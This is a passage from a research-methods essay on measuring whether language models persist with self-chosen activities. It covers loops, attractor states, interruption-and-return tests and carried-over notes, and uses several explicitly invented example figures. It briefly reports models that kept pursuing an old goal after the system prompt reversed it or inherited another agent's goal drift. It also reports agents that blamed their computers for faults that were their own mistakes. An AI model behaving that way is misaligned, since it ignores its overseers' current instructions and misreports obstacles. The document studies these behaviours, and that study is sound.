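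Of the five counts, turns seem the most practical basis for a persistence measure because they are visible, comparable between providers and easy to label.

 Whichever count the tester chooses, it will be misleading if the model is going round in circles.

### Loops as false persistence

A long run can include a lot of repetition. In Kozachek and Srivastava's workplaces, the model spent 27.3% of all turns re-reading files and only 7.9% reading the workplace's records for the first time. The files changed only when the model edited them, so most of the re-reading can't have given it new information, though some was sensible, for example to compare two tables.

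Counting turns can make a model that repeats itself look more persistent than one that finishes its work. In two runs that Kozachek and Srivastava selected as case studies, both models were in the waterway workplace with the instruction "Do what you want." Claude Sonnet 4 read every file once, stated that its understanding was complete, and finished at turn 9. Mistral Small was still repeating itself at the 50-turn limit. If both runs are labeled "reading the records", Mistral Small appears more than five times as persistent, although Claude Sonnet 4 had already covered all the material. The same problem can occur with an explicit task. When the instruction was to write a summary, DeepSeek-V3 finished in three turns, while Llama 3.1 8B rewrote its summary for all 50.

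Tim Kellogg tested what happens when a model has no files and receives no new input. *What Happens When You Leave an AI Alone?* (2025), written by Strix, an AI agent that Kellogg runs on Claude Opus 4.5, describes the experiments. GPT-4o-mini ran for 30 iterations with an instruction to follow its curiosity. The post reports a "collapse fraction" of 47%, which it doesn't define exactly but which roughly means the share of the output that had collapsed into repetition. The model kept listing topics it could explore and never began on one, so a tester with a category for "planning" would have recorded very persistent planning.

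Adding a description of a persona to the context reduced the collapse fraction to 34%. In a further test, however, two other personas, one 651 lines long and the other four, gave 47% to 49%, about the same as no persona. The personas did change the subject of the repetition. Another model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B, ended up repeatedly converting hours to minutes and minutes to seconds. These are informal experiments with few models, so the percentages matter less than the kinds of repetition found.

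Models also loop when they have real tasks. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as a loop if the model repeats an earlier tool call with identical arguments and gets the same result. On CodeGym, a benchmark whose tasks need many tool calls, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs even when it could see its full history, and more often when a summary replaced older turns. With summaries, the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs in which it looped and 12% of the others. Loops may cause some of these failures, but a hard task could also cause both the loop and the failure.

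### Conversations that settle into a pattern

Researchers have studied the same tendency by connecting two copies of a model and letting them talk. An attractor state is a pattern that such conversations settle into from many different opening prompts. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026), a study on the Alignment Forum, aryaj, Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan ran each model for 30 turns from five open-ended prompts. Each model tended towards its own pattern. Copies of GPT-5.2 designed frameworks and kept producing new numbered versions of them. When asked to talk about climbing, they began normally but ended by sending each other the same line about how gyms grade their routes.

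The researchers then wrote a system prompt that forbade GPT-5.2 from designing frameworks, writing code or using numbered versions. The conversation began with ordinary talk about busy lives, but by turn 22 the two copies had built a branching scheme for making decisions. With both the ban and the climbing topic, three runs stayed on climbing, though in very technical detail. So a direct instruction doesn't always stop the pattern, but a concrete topic can at least redirect it.

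Anthropic used a similar set-up on a larger scale for the Mythos Preview system card, with 200 conversations of 30 turns each for every model. Some pairs began by inventing a small task to do together but dropped it within a few turns. They then either signalled that the conversation should end or began repeating themselves. For Claude Opus 4.6, 57% of conversations ended in exchanges of single emojis. Claude Mythos Preview stayed coherent, but 55% of its conversations ended in circular discussion of why they couldn't end. When models have no working way to end a conversation, a tester could easily mistake this kind of discussion for a lasting interest in endings.

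An attractor state may not reflect a preference, even though no user is steering the conversation. One reader of the Alignment Forum study suggested that GPT-5.2 has a preference for engineering. Another replied that small local biases could produce the same result, and compared the model to a person who eats every potato chip in the bowl despite being full. Scott Alexander similarly argues in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* that a bias too slight to notice in one response can grow very large when a model keeps building on its own output.

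In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) tested whether the patterns belong to particular models. They had copies of each model debate 20 controversial topics for up to 20 turns. They converted each response into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, then subtracted the average for the topic. Conversations of different models started close together and moved apart. For each model, they calculated the mean squared distance between its final responses and those of the nearest other model, then divided it by the spread of the model's own final responses. The ratio was above 1 for all eight models, which Ko and Geiping took as evidence that different models' conversations end in separate regions.

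That threshold is too low, because the distance between two sets always includes the spread of each. Two models with identical end regions would score 2, and four of the eight scored below that. Better evidence is that selected models returned to similar regions when rerun with three different random seeds, and that conversations without assigned sides also separated by model. The end regions therefore seem to be real for at least some models, but a habit of style would produce them as well as an interest in a subject would.

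### How a transcript reinforces its own continuation

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how repetition in a model's context affects the next token. They took a sentence, repeated it up to 100 times, and recorded the average probability of its tokens at each repetition:

TP_n = (1/L) Σ_l P(x_l | the first n copies and the words of the current copy before x_l)

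Here L is the number of tokens in the sentence and x_l is its l-th token. After one earlier copy, the probability had risen for more than 90% of tokens, and it kept rising with further copies until it levelled off. The effect was stronger for ordinary sentences than for strings of random words. A model's own output consists of text to which it assigns high probability, so the model is especially likely to repeat it.

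Xu and colleagues used a 750-million-parameter model, which is small by current standards. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found the effect in larger models too, and showed that even one repeated token can start it. The same sensitivity to patterns lets a model pick up a format from a few examples, which is one reason developers can't simply remove it. According to *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), word-for-word loops are still especially visible in long chats and in small models that people run on their own computers.

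Reinforcement explains why a loop continues, but not what starts it. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) describes repetition as a fallback for a model that is uncertain about what comes next. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, show how this can happen. Suppose that in the training data the right next step has a probability of 0.7 and an easy step back has 0.3. If the model can't distinguish the right step from four others, it splits the 0.7 evenly among the five, giving each 0.14. The easy step back, still at 0.3, is then the most likely choice, and at a low temperature the model will take it again and again.

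Pipis and colleagues found more loops on harder problems for most of the models they tested. With no randomness in the sampling, OpenThinker-3 1.5B looped on 51% of the hard problems from a mathematics contest and 13% of the easy ones. In any comparison between activities, then, a model may stay longer on a much harder puzzle because it is stuck.

The environment can also contribute to repetition. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a model tries to open a mechanical lockbox. When it fails to move a joint, the box looks the same as before, so the model receives nothing that might prompt a different attempt. However, a visible history doesn't always encourage repetition. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B was much less likely to repeat a completed call when the record of it remained in the context.

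### Tests for separating work from loops

The simplest test is whether a turn adds anything new. Following Chen and colleagues, let s_t = 1 if the same tool call has already returned the same result earlier in the run, and 0 otherwise. The share of turns with new work on activity k is then

Σ_t 1[a_t = k] · (1 − s_t) / N

which gives the 45% in the worked example. The rule has to include the result, because the same call can return something different later. In Qwen3-8B's runs with summaries, 29.9% of repeated calls brought back new information.

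Whether a run counts as repetitive can depend on how strict the rule is. In a hypothetical run, a model reads files A, B and C in that order four times, for 12 turns in all. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the last nine turns are repeats. *Probing an Embodied LLM* defines a loop as a sequence of at least three actions that occurs at least twice, so this run would also contain a loop under that definition. But OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, classifies an agent as stuck only when the same action returns the same result four times in a row, so it would not flag this run.

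Exact matching also misses repetition in different words. For text, a tester can measure how similar each response is to the previous one, as Kellogg did, or compress the whole transcript, since repetitive text compresses more. When a reader of the Alignment Forum study compressed its files, the one for Trinity Large, which often repeated itself word for word, shrank by a factor of 57, and the one for GPT-5.2 by about 11. The factor also depends on a file's length and format, so it is useful only for comparing transcripts of similar length and format.

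Strix points out that a measure of shared words misses repeated ideas and templates. In another reader's experiment, for example, two copies of GPT-4o kept filling in the same six-step plan for involving stakeholders. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) tries to catch such cases in tool use by looking for consecutive groups of actions that are similar but not necessarily identical. This finds more loops, but it will also flag a programmer's normal cycle of editing and testing. A measure of novelty also can't show whether new text is useful. GPT-4o-mini's lists of possible topics could include a new topic every time without being useful.

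A second test is whether the product changes. The harness can save the files after every turn, and the tester can check whether the program does more than before or the report covers more of the records. *TIDE* (2026) measures the opposite, the share of actions that lead back to where the model started:

loop ratio = actions spent in cycles / all actions

A cycle is a sequence of actions that begins and ends in the same state of the environment, and an action that changes nothing counts as a cycle of one. If a model adds a paragraph, deletes it, and then makes eight useful edits, two of its ten actions form a cycle, so the loop ratio is 2/10. The loop ratio detects work that a model does and then undoes, which a check for changed files would miss.

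Reading and planning don't change any files, so if the "state" covers only the files, Claude Sonnet 4's nine turns of careful reading count almost entirely as loops. For reading, the tester can add the set of opened files to the state, so that opening a file for the first time counts as a change. Changes can also be trivial. Llama 3.1 8B altered or rewrote its summary for fifty turns, and GPT-5.2's numbered versions were all different. Someone has to judge whether each new version is better, and people agree poorly on such questions, as the practitioners' workplace ratings showed.

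The third test is what the model does after it finishes the work. The tester can choose an activity with a clear end, such as a puzzle with one solution, and provide a second puzzle of the same kind and a way to stop. A model that solves the first puzzle and opens the second is continuing the activity. If it solves the first one again, it is probably looping. If it stops, it may have spent its earlier turns trying to complete what looked like a task.

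This test can't be used on the many activities that have no clear end, such as writing stories or improving a simulator. Where there is an end, a message like "puzzle solved" may itself make the model stop, because such messages often mark the end of a task in training. Showing the solved puzzle without comment partly avoids this. A model may also start looping before it reaches the end, and then the test never takes place.

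The three tests fail in different ways, so it makes sense to apply the first two to every run and use the third in a separate set of runs. The tester should run the detectors after the session ends. The detector in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* warns the model when it finds a loop, which is useful for getting work done but would interrupt the behaviour a persistence test is meant to observe. Blocking repeated calls isn't a solution either. When Chen and colleagues did so, Qwen3-8B still attempted a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the block.

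### Activities that are properly repetitive

Some activities require repetition. A model that watches a river gauge has to read it repeatedly, and most readings will be the same. A programmer reruns the same tests after every edit, and "all tests passed" is useful information even the tenth time. Chen and colleagues' rule would count both as loops. Similarly, a poem with a refrain would fail a test based on new words.

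In the programming case, the tester can compare the state of the program as well as the call and the result. Rerunning the tests then counts as new work only if the program has changed since the last run. For the river gauge, it is better to change the reading at a turn chosen in advance. A model that is really monitoring the gauge should respond to a sudden rise, for example by recording it or checking another station, while a model stuck in a loop is more likely to just request the next reading. A model may also fail to respond because it misread the number or saw no reason to act, so the tester needs to repeat the check over many runs.

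For any activity of this kind, the tester should fix the rule for which repeats count as work before the main runs, along with the category definitions. The report can then give two figures for each activity, one for all turns and one that leaves out repeats that don't count as work.

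## Measuring return after an interruption

A model that spends forty turns on puzzles may do so partly because each turn adds another example for it to continue. An interruption breaks up that sequence. If the harness assigns an unrelated task and then lets the model choose freely again, the model has to make a new choice to return to the puzzles. Psychologists have interrupted people to see whether they return to a task since the 1920s. Their main difficulty was the lack of a baseline, which is much easier to measure with language models.

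### Interrupted tasks in people

The psychologist Kurt Lewin proposed that an intention creates an inner tension that lasts until the person fulfils it. Two studies grew out of this idea. In 1927 Bluma Zeigarnik reported that people remember interrupted tasks better than completed ones (the Zeigarnik effect). A year later Maria Ovsiankina reported that people tend to resume interrupted tasks of their own accord when they get the chance (the Ovsiankina effect).

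*Interruption, recall and resumption* (Ghibellini and Meier, 2025) pooled the research on both effects and found support only for Ovsiankina's. Across 38 publications, participants recalled 0.99 interrupted tasks for every completed one, so interruption gave no memory advantage. Across 21 publications, they resumed interrupted tasks about 67% of the time, with averages for single publications ranging from 36% to 100%. In a 1969 study, some patients with severe amnesia went back to a puzzle they couldn't recall, though they may just have been bored. It therefore makes sense to observe what a model does after an interruption instead of asking what it remembers.

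Ghibellini and Meier describe 67% as well above the chance rate of 50%, but that baseline is right only if people would otherwise take up the task half the time. Someone left alone with a puzzle and little else to do might well pick it up more often. Ghibellini and Meier acknowledge that the studies differ too much to allow a common baseline, so they treat the 67% as indicative only. Some experimenters left people in the room with or without other things to do, while others gave them new tasks and observed whether they resisted.

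Resuming a task is also not the same as enjoying it. In an experiment by McGraw and Fiala (1982), people who knew in advance that they would be paid for taking part resumed an interrupted puzzle less often, which suggests that intrinsic motivation plays a role. But Reeve, Cole and Olson (1986) found that signs of competence increased how long people continued after resuming more than how often they resumed. Their participants also kept working on puzzles after completing them, which a need to finish can't explain. A tester should likewise record whether a model returns to a task and how long it then continues.

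### The procedure

The test on a language model has four steps:

1. The harness opens a free-choice period with at least two activities and a way to stop.
2. After the model has spent a set number of turns on one activity, the harness interrupts it with an unrelated assigned task, such as sorting a list of addresses.
3. When the model has finished that task, the harness offers the original options again without mentioning the earlier choice.
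4. The tester records whether the model returns, after how many turns, and whether it continues the old product or starts afresh.

The tester has to decide in advance when to interrupt. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted web-browsing agents at 60% of the length of an earlier run on the same request. A self-chosen activity has no expected length, so it is more practical to interrupt after a set number of turns on it. The task assigned as the interruption should be short, have a clear end and be identical in every run. It should also differ from all the options, and the options should differ from one another, because people return less often when an alternative resembles the interrupted task. The message after the assigned task also needs fixed wording, since even a small hint could change the result.

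The earlier work must still be intact when the model gets its second choice. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave each of several coding tasks its own working copy of the software, so that work on one could not overwrite another. A free-choice test needs the same protection, because the assigned task might otherwise damage the half-built simulator and make returning to it pointless.

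To record how quickly models return, the tester can adapt a curve that Zou and colleagues used for success after an interruption:

R(k) = (1/N) Σ_i 1[r_i ≤ k]

Here N is the number of interrupted runs, and r_i is the number of turns from the second offer until run i is back on the earlier activity. Runs that never return, including those in which the model stops, count as failures at every k. The curve never falls as k increases, so a long enough window makes almost any model look persistent. For example, a model that picks puzzles with probability 0.3 on every turn, regardless of its earlier choices, would "return" within five turns in 83% of runs. The tester therefore has to choose k beforehand and apply the same window to the fresh runs. The simplest window is the model's first activity after the offer, ignoring housekeeping such as listing files.

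Whether a restart counts as a return depends on the purpose of the test. In *Joi-Bench-Task*, a benchmark of voice agents, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted spoken reports and counted a full restart as a failure, because the agent's job was to deliver the rest of the report. In a free-choice period, a model that ignores its half-built simulator and writes a new one has returned to the activity of building a simulator but not to the one it started. The tester should report returns to the activity separately from returns to the unfinished product.

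### Net return

Net return is the return rate minus the rate at which fresh runs choose the same activity. The subtraction corrects for the model's baseline tendency to choose that activity.

In an invented example, the harness interrupts 30 runs in which the model had been working on puzzles. Afterwards, 24 of them go back to puzzles (80%). Of 30 fresh runs, 18 choose puzzles (60%). Net return is therefore 20 percentage points, and an approximate 95% interval is

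0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 30) = 0.20 ± 0.23

or from about −3 to 43 points. The result is inconclusive, because it fits both no persistence at all and a very strong tendency to return. If the true rates were 80% and 60%, the tester would need about 80 runs in each group for an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero.

Net return also depends on how often fresh runs choose the activity. If 95% of them choose puzzles, net return can't exceed 5 percentage points, however persistent the model is. Pilot runs can show whether one option dominates, and the tester can then replace it. Net return can also be negative, for instance if the model prefers something it hasn't done yet.

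The fresh runs must match the interrupted ones closely. A run enters the interrupted group only if the model initially chose puzzles. If the menu order varies and the model favours the first option, puzzles will be at the top of the menu unusually often in this group. Fresh runs with evenly mixed menus would then choose puzzles less often, and net return would be too high. Pairing each interrupted run with a fresh run that has the same menu prevents this. If the interrupted runs had been on different activities, a fresh run counts as a match only when it chooses the activity that its paired run had been on.

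The assigned task could also affect the choice by itself. After sorting addresses, a model might prefer puzzles to articles whether or not it had worked on puzzles before. Extra runs that start with the assigned task and then offer the menu would show whether this happens.

### The transcript in view

After the interruption, the earlier work is still in the model's context and may prompt the model to continue it. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong this effect can be. The researchers took situations from the middle of simulated tasks, replaced the task description with "xxxx", and told models they could ask for clarification. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, GPT-5.6-Sol acted without asking in 99.7% of responses when the history and surroundings suggested a next step, and in 28.9% when they left a choice open. The model could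 therefore carry on without a stated goal. The two kinds of situation also differed in other ways, and offering the menu again creates an open choice, so the effect may be weaker in a return test.

The usual control is a transcript in which another agent did the activity. The tester can label the record of one run as another agent's work and place it before the same assigned task and menu. If the model then chooses puzzles as often as it does after its own work, the text alone can explain the return. The label is needed because a copy that receives the transcript as its own is in the same position as the model that wrote it.

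Some evidence suggests that it matters whether earlier work is labelled as the model's own. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked models about the latitude of cities and then let them revise their answers after advice. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model, visibility made no significant difference (33.2% visible, 31.3% hidden). If activities work the same way, a model would return more often to work labelled as its own. That might reflect a learned habit of staying consistent rather than an interest in puzzles.

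However, another agent's transcript isn't always harmless. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise profit in a stock-trading simulation, but started them from a 30-step transcript in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from that goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal when they started from scratch, adopted the drift, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini did not. Because the transcript can influence some models, other-agent runs can't replace fresh runs as the baseline, and it is safer to report both.

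A model's own transcript can outweigh an instruction. When Menon and colleagues reversed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched to the new one, which is another reason to use the same reasoning setting throughout.

Showing another agent doing something the model rarely chooses can make the control more sensitive. If 10% of fresh runs read articles but 60% do so after seeing another agent read them, the transcript has a large effect that does not depend on the model's earlier choice. Removing the transcript altogether instead tests whether the model resumes an activity in a new context.

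### Unfinished work as an instruction

Developers train language models to complete tasks, so a model may treat a half-solved puzzle as an instruction to finish it, even if nobody has asked it to. To control for this, researchers can interrupt some runs midway through a puzzle and others just after the model has solved one, with another puzzle of the same kind available. If the model returns only to the half-solved puzzle, it is probably completing a task. If it also starts a new puzzle after solving the last one, its behaviour is closer to that of the people in Reeve's experiment who continued after they had finished.

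Both groups should spend the same number of turns on puzzles before the interruption. The tester can arrange this by using puzzles of different lengths, so that after eight turns the model has either solved a short one or half-solved a long one. The tester should also check the last turn before the interruption, because a remark such as "next I'll try the corner pieces" can work like an instruction. For activities without a clear end, such as writing stories, the tester may have to treat the end of a chapter as the point of completion.

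The following results are also invented, with 300 runs in each group.

| Runs | Chose puzzles |
|---|---|
| Interrupted midway through a puzzle | 240 (80%) |
| Fresh | 180 (60%) |
| Shown another agent's half-solved puzzle | 225 (75%) |
| Interrupted just after solving a puzzle | 186 (62%) |

Net return is again 20 points, but the interval now runs from 13 to 27 and excludes zero. The most likely explanation is that the model completes unfinished work it can see, whoever began it. It is nearly as likely to take up another agent's half-solved puzzle as its own, and the 5-point difference could be chance. After solving a puzzle, it chooses another about as often as a fresh run does. Net return alone is therefore not enough to show that the model persists with puzzles.

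### Experiments on interrupted agents

Several experiments from 2026 interrupt language-model agents, but they all use assigned tasks, so they test whether an agent can return to a task when someone wants it to, not whether it chooses to.

In the most careful comparison, Chang and colleagues ran 200 coding tasks in matched pairs of sessions, one uninterrupted and one in which the agent also worked on four other unfinished tasks. Across seven coding agents, switching lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 11.5 percentage points. Agents sometimes confused the requirements of different tasks or lost track of what they had done. The harness prompted every return, so the experiment did not measure whether agents prefer to return to unfinished tasks.

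The voice agents in *Joi-Bench-Task* included GPT Live 1.0, Grok Voice 3.0 and Gemini 3.8 Live, all released in autumn 2026. The agents were instructed to resume unfinished reports, but four of the five left out at least 23% of the required information on average when a user interrupted them.

Because of these failures, a model that doesn't return in a free-choice test may have lost track of its work rather than lost interest. The tester can check this with separate runs in which the harness tells the model to go back and continue. If the model often fails even then, a low return rate is weak evidence about what it would choose.

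Robot navigation provides the best evidence on repeated interruptions. In *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interrupted simulated robots once, twice, or with one interruption inside another, and repeated the next instruction each time the original task resumed. With their method, success was lower after the second interruption than after the first in two sets of tasks (38.7% against 53.8% in one) but higher in the third (66.0% against 44.0%). A tester who interrupts the same run several times should therefore report each return separately.

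Other experiments differ more from the procedure described here. Zou and colleagues interrupted agents by changing the request they were working on, so the agents had no earlier activity to return to. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) measured whether three models still followed a formatting instruction while solving another problem, which is closer to remembering to do something than to resuming an activity. Compliance fell by 2–21%, with the largest drop for instructions about how to end the response.

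No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have interrupted an activity that a language model chose and then measured whether the model returned to it. Repeat visits to a preferred room in a virtual environment would not count, because the model can make them without being interrupted. In the closest set-up, Kozachek and Srivastava let models choose what to do but did not interrupt them.

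Their results also suggest that interrupting a model after it has produced something would take many runs, since only 305 of the 1,800 open-ended runs (17%) produced any file. With models like these, a tester who wanted 30 interrupted runs with a product to return to would have to start about 180. Interrupting a model while it reads would be easier, but there would be no product, so the tester could record only whether it went back to reading and whether it opened files it hadn't seen before.

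## Measuring resumption in a new context

In a return test, the transcript of the model's work before the interruption is still in its context. A new context doesn't include that transcript, and the model's weights retain nothing from the first context because running a model doesn't change them. Any difference from a fresh run must therefore come from text or files that the harness carried over.

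### What can carry an activity over

In a hypothetical example, a model has half-built a simulator of bird flocks when its context ends. It may have left itself a note such as "next: add wind", which works much like an instruction. It may have left only the unfinished program, which a model may be inclined to finish. The harness may have summarised the first context and put the summary at the top of the second. Even if nothing carries over to the second context, the model may build a flock simulator again because it tends to build one whenever it is free to choose.

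Fresh runs show how strong that tendency is. If C is the material carried over, its effect on activity k is

P(k | new context with C) − P(k | fresh run)

This is the same correction as in net return, and both groups again need the same options. The difference between the groups measures the total effect of the carried material, but not whether the note, the program or the summary was responsible. To separate their effects, the tester has to change each one separately, which the longest-running experiments have not done.

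### Szeider's ten cycles

Szeider's 2025 experiment superficially resembles a test of resumption because it has ten cycles and a memory store. He ran each of six models (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) three times. In each cycle, the model could reason, use its tools and give a closing response. It could write, read, search and delete named entries in the memory store. Opus 4.1 ended its runs with an average of 31.7 entries, and Grok 4 with 5.7.

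Every cycle opened with the same message, which told the model that it had no task and could do what it wanted. The message also described the closing response as a "private note to yourself in the next cycle, not to a user". The harness passed this note on through a template for reflection and planning.

In cycles 1 and 2 of O3-B, one of Szeider's three o3 runs, the model set itself the objective of building a knowledge base and began with ant colonies. Its outline covered ant colony optimisation, a method in which simulated ants mark good routes with "pheromone" so that later ants favour them. In cycles 3 to 5, it examined how such algorithms fail, proposed a negative pheromone as a penalty, and wrote a new algorithm in pseudocode.

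In cycles 6 and 7 the model analysed a toy version with two paths and derived the conditions for it to be stable. It also connected the negative pheromone to a technique for steering learning systems away from hazardous actions. In cycles 8 and 9 it planned a simulated experiment over three cycles, then wrote a Python script for it, although it had no way to run code. In cycle 10 it worked through the script in text, found four bugs and planned to fix them.

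If "ant algorithms" counts as one activity, O3-B stayed on it from beginning to end. The operator probably had little influence on this, since o3 sent fewer than one message per run on average and the operator normally wrote only in reply. But in later cycles the model was largely carrying out plans it had made in earlier ones. It had scheduled the work on the experiment in advance, and after writing the script it noted two possible problems to examine later. The record would look the same whether the model simply followed its last note or reconsidered its options in every cycle and chose ants each time.

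The template also asked the model for a plan, which it might not have made unprompted. The original objective may also have come partly from the opening message. That message described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", and O3-B's stated aim was to build its knowledge base "through continuous exploration".

A more basic problem is that the opening message told the model it would have its "full message and thought history" in every cycle. O3-B could therefore see its earlier work as well as its notes. The ten cycles are closer to ten re-prompts within one run than to ten new contexts, so they can't measure resumption even if the model ignored every note.

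A note doesn't always determine what a model does next. In one Gemini 2.5 Pro run, the model predicted that it would begin the following cycle by messaging the operator about predictability. Instead, it began by reading its stored description of itself, then spent the cycle analysing why the prediction had failed. The model stayed on the topic but didn't begin with the predicted step, so a tester should record topic and step separately.

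### Self-chosen goals in the AI Village

The AI Village, a long-running project of the research group AI Digest, has real context boundaries. According to the project's FAQ, the harness prompts an agent about every 40 actions to write down what it wants to remember. The agent then starts a new session with its updated memory. Each agent has a computer and an internet connection, and the agents share a group chat. The organisers usually assign a goal for the week, but in some weeks they let the agents choose.

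AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) covers one such week in October 2025, with 15 hours of running time over five days. Some agents kept the same project throughout. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made computer-generated art, o3 tried to build a working bot to fetch NASA's astronomy picture of the day, and GPT-5 archived AI research papers, with a break to help other agents with a chart.

Other agents switched projects. Claude Opus 4.1 compared online learning platforms for two days, then wrote a framework for AI ethics and a history of the Village, and on the fourth day built a timeline of AI development. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up on an automatic news tool after repeated login and permission problems, compiled a news digest by hand, and ended the week testing collaboration software.

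The organisers influenced both groups. In their opening message, they ruled out documents, spreadsheets and reports of supposed bugs, and asked every agent to begin each day by stating its current goal. Restating a goal every morning gives an agent a reason to keep it that has little to do with the activity. On the third day, an organiser reminded the agents to concentrate on their own goals and stop waiting around. Opus 4.1 changed projects that day, perhaps because of the reminder. Gemini's switch looks more like a response to obstacles than a loss of interest, and an organiser helped it with the script for its digest.

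The strongest sign of persistence came after the free week ended. AI Digest's *Each agent*, a summary of the following week, describes o3 still debugging the picture bot, although every agent had by then been assigned to build a personal website. An agent that wanted only to follow instructions would have dropped the bot. But the bot was broken, and o3's memory very likely listed the faults, so this may be another case of a model completing unfinished work.

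For the free week in December 2025, which AI Digest also titled *Each agent* (2025), the organisers asked the agents to pick something entirely new and to note this in their memories. This makes the week a poor test of whether old projects survive, because the memories carried across the boundary included the instruction to start something new. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to correspond with people about philosophy and seems to have kept at it. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 worked on emptying their inboxes, but this was hardly a free choice because the organisers had suggested it as a side project.

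Two Gemini agents began the December week by listing supposed faults in their computers. On the second day an organiser explained that most of the faults were their own mistakes, and both changed course. Gemini 2.5 Pro called further work on its "Atlas of Friction" a waste of time. It then spent two and a half days trying to receive one file, mostly because it was stuck.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the narratives on these pages, and each page carries a warning about possible inaccuracies. In the October narrative, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempts its seventh and eighth artworks on the third day but makes its fifth and sixth on the last. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026), which covers a free week in February with newer models, first credits Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 24 essays and later with 52 "in a single day", although the 52 appear to include the earlier ones. The organisers' opening messages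 are more reliable because the pages reproduce them in full.

The transcripts are the best source for measuring resumption in these weeks. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* contains thousands of hours of agent activity and is available on request. The agents also store their projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the dates of saved changes provide a second record. That record has gaps too, because during the February week several agents did not detect that their uploads had failed.

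The Village also shows why a missing activity is weak evidence of lost interest. According to its FAQ, an agent may leave its Twitter account out of its memory and never tweet again. An agent may also fail to follow a rule that is still in its memory. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) reports that in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 sent the same feedback twice despite a rule in its memory to check for earlier messages. The model concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves" and turned the rules into steps to carry out at fixed points.

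### One model with two sets of notes

A longer project, *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), provides a rough comparison between trained tendencies and carried material. It ran six agents for about twelve weeks and gave each new session files that the agent had written about how to act and who it was. One agent, sami, addressed its file "To the next self who wakes up". Sami and another agent, uro, both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but sami mainly wrote essays while uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music.

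If the model's trained tendencies were all that mattered, sami and uro should have ended up doing much the same thing. They didn't, which suggests that the files helped keep each agent on its own course. But the two agents also met different people and received different messages. For example, sami built a game largely because of a stranger's comment.

The researchers also changed the system during the project. They removed an instruction that the agents had no independent goals and began describing them as artificial life. The agents then started far more activities without a message from anyone. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the effect of the agents' own tendencies from that of the new description. Swapping the two agents' files while keeping everything else fixed would have been more informative.

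### Deleting, cutting and swapping the notes

To find out what carries an activity over, the tester can let a model work on it for a set number of turns, end the context, and copy everything the model left. Each new context then receives a different version of this material, along with the same menu of activities. Deleting everything simply produces a fresh run. Three other versions are useful:

- **Delete the notes.** The new context contains the half-built simulator but nothing the model wrote about it.
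- **Remove the plans.** The files stay, and so does the record of what the model did, but the tester cuts every statement about what to do next.
- **Swap the notes.** The new context contains the notes and files from another run of the same model, which had chosen a different activity.

The following table gives the expected result under four explanations of why a model resumed the simulator.

| Explanation | Notes deleted | Plans removed | Notes swapped |
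|---|---|---|---|
| The model tends to choose simulators anyway | Same rate as fresh runs | Same rate as fresh runs | Still chooses simulators |
| It follows its plan | Falls to the fresh rate | Falls to the fresh rate | Follows the other run's plan |
| It completes work it can see | Stays high | Stays high | Completes the other run's work |
| It chooses again in light of what it did | Falls, unless the files reveal enough | Stays high | Depends on what the other record describes |

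Removing the plans is the best way to tell whether the model is following them or choosing the task again, but a high resumption rate could also mean that the model is finishing incomplete work it can see. Using a finished simulator can distinguish this from a renewed choice, as a solved puzzle does in a return test. If the model reads that it completed the first simulator and then starts a second, neither a plan nor visibly incomplete work explains why.

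In an invented example, the tester runs 200 new contexts of each kind. The model resumes the simulator in 82% of them with everything intact, 41% without the plans and 35% without any notes, and 30% of fresh runs choose a simulator. Of the 52 points above the fresh rate, 41 are lost when the plans are removed, 6 more when the record is removed and the last 5 when the files are removed. The 41-point drop is far too large to be due to chance, but the two smaller drops could be. With these results, the model would mostly be following its own plan.

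Even after the plans are cut from the notes, traces of them can remain in a comment such as "to do: add wind", a file name, or a list of known bugs, so a person or another model should check the remaining text. The cut also shortens the notes, so a control version that removes the same amount of unrelated text is worth running.

If the model follows the swapped notes, they are enough to direct it, whoever wrote them. Further runs that label the notes as another agent's can test whether it matters who the model is told wrote them, as with transcripts in a return test.

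Replacing one model with a different one can show how far a trained tendency persists despite the notes the previous model left. Szeider had most of the setup for this test. After the tenth cycle, he replaced the model behind each agent and kept the history, but he asked the new model only to rate the agent's apparent experience. Giving the new model one more free cycle would have shown whether Claude Opus 4.1, which explored its own nature in all three of its own runs, would have continued fixing o3's ant algorithm.

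### When the harness drops old turns

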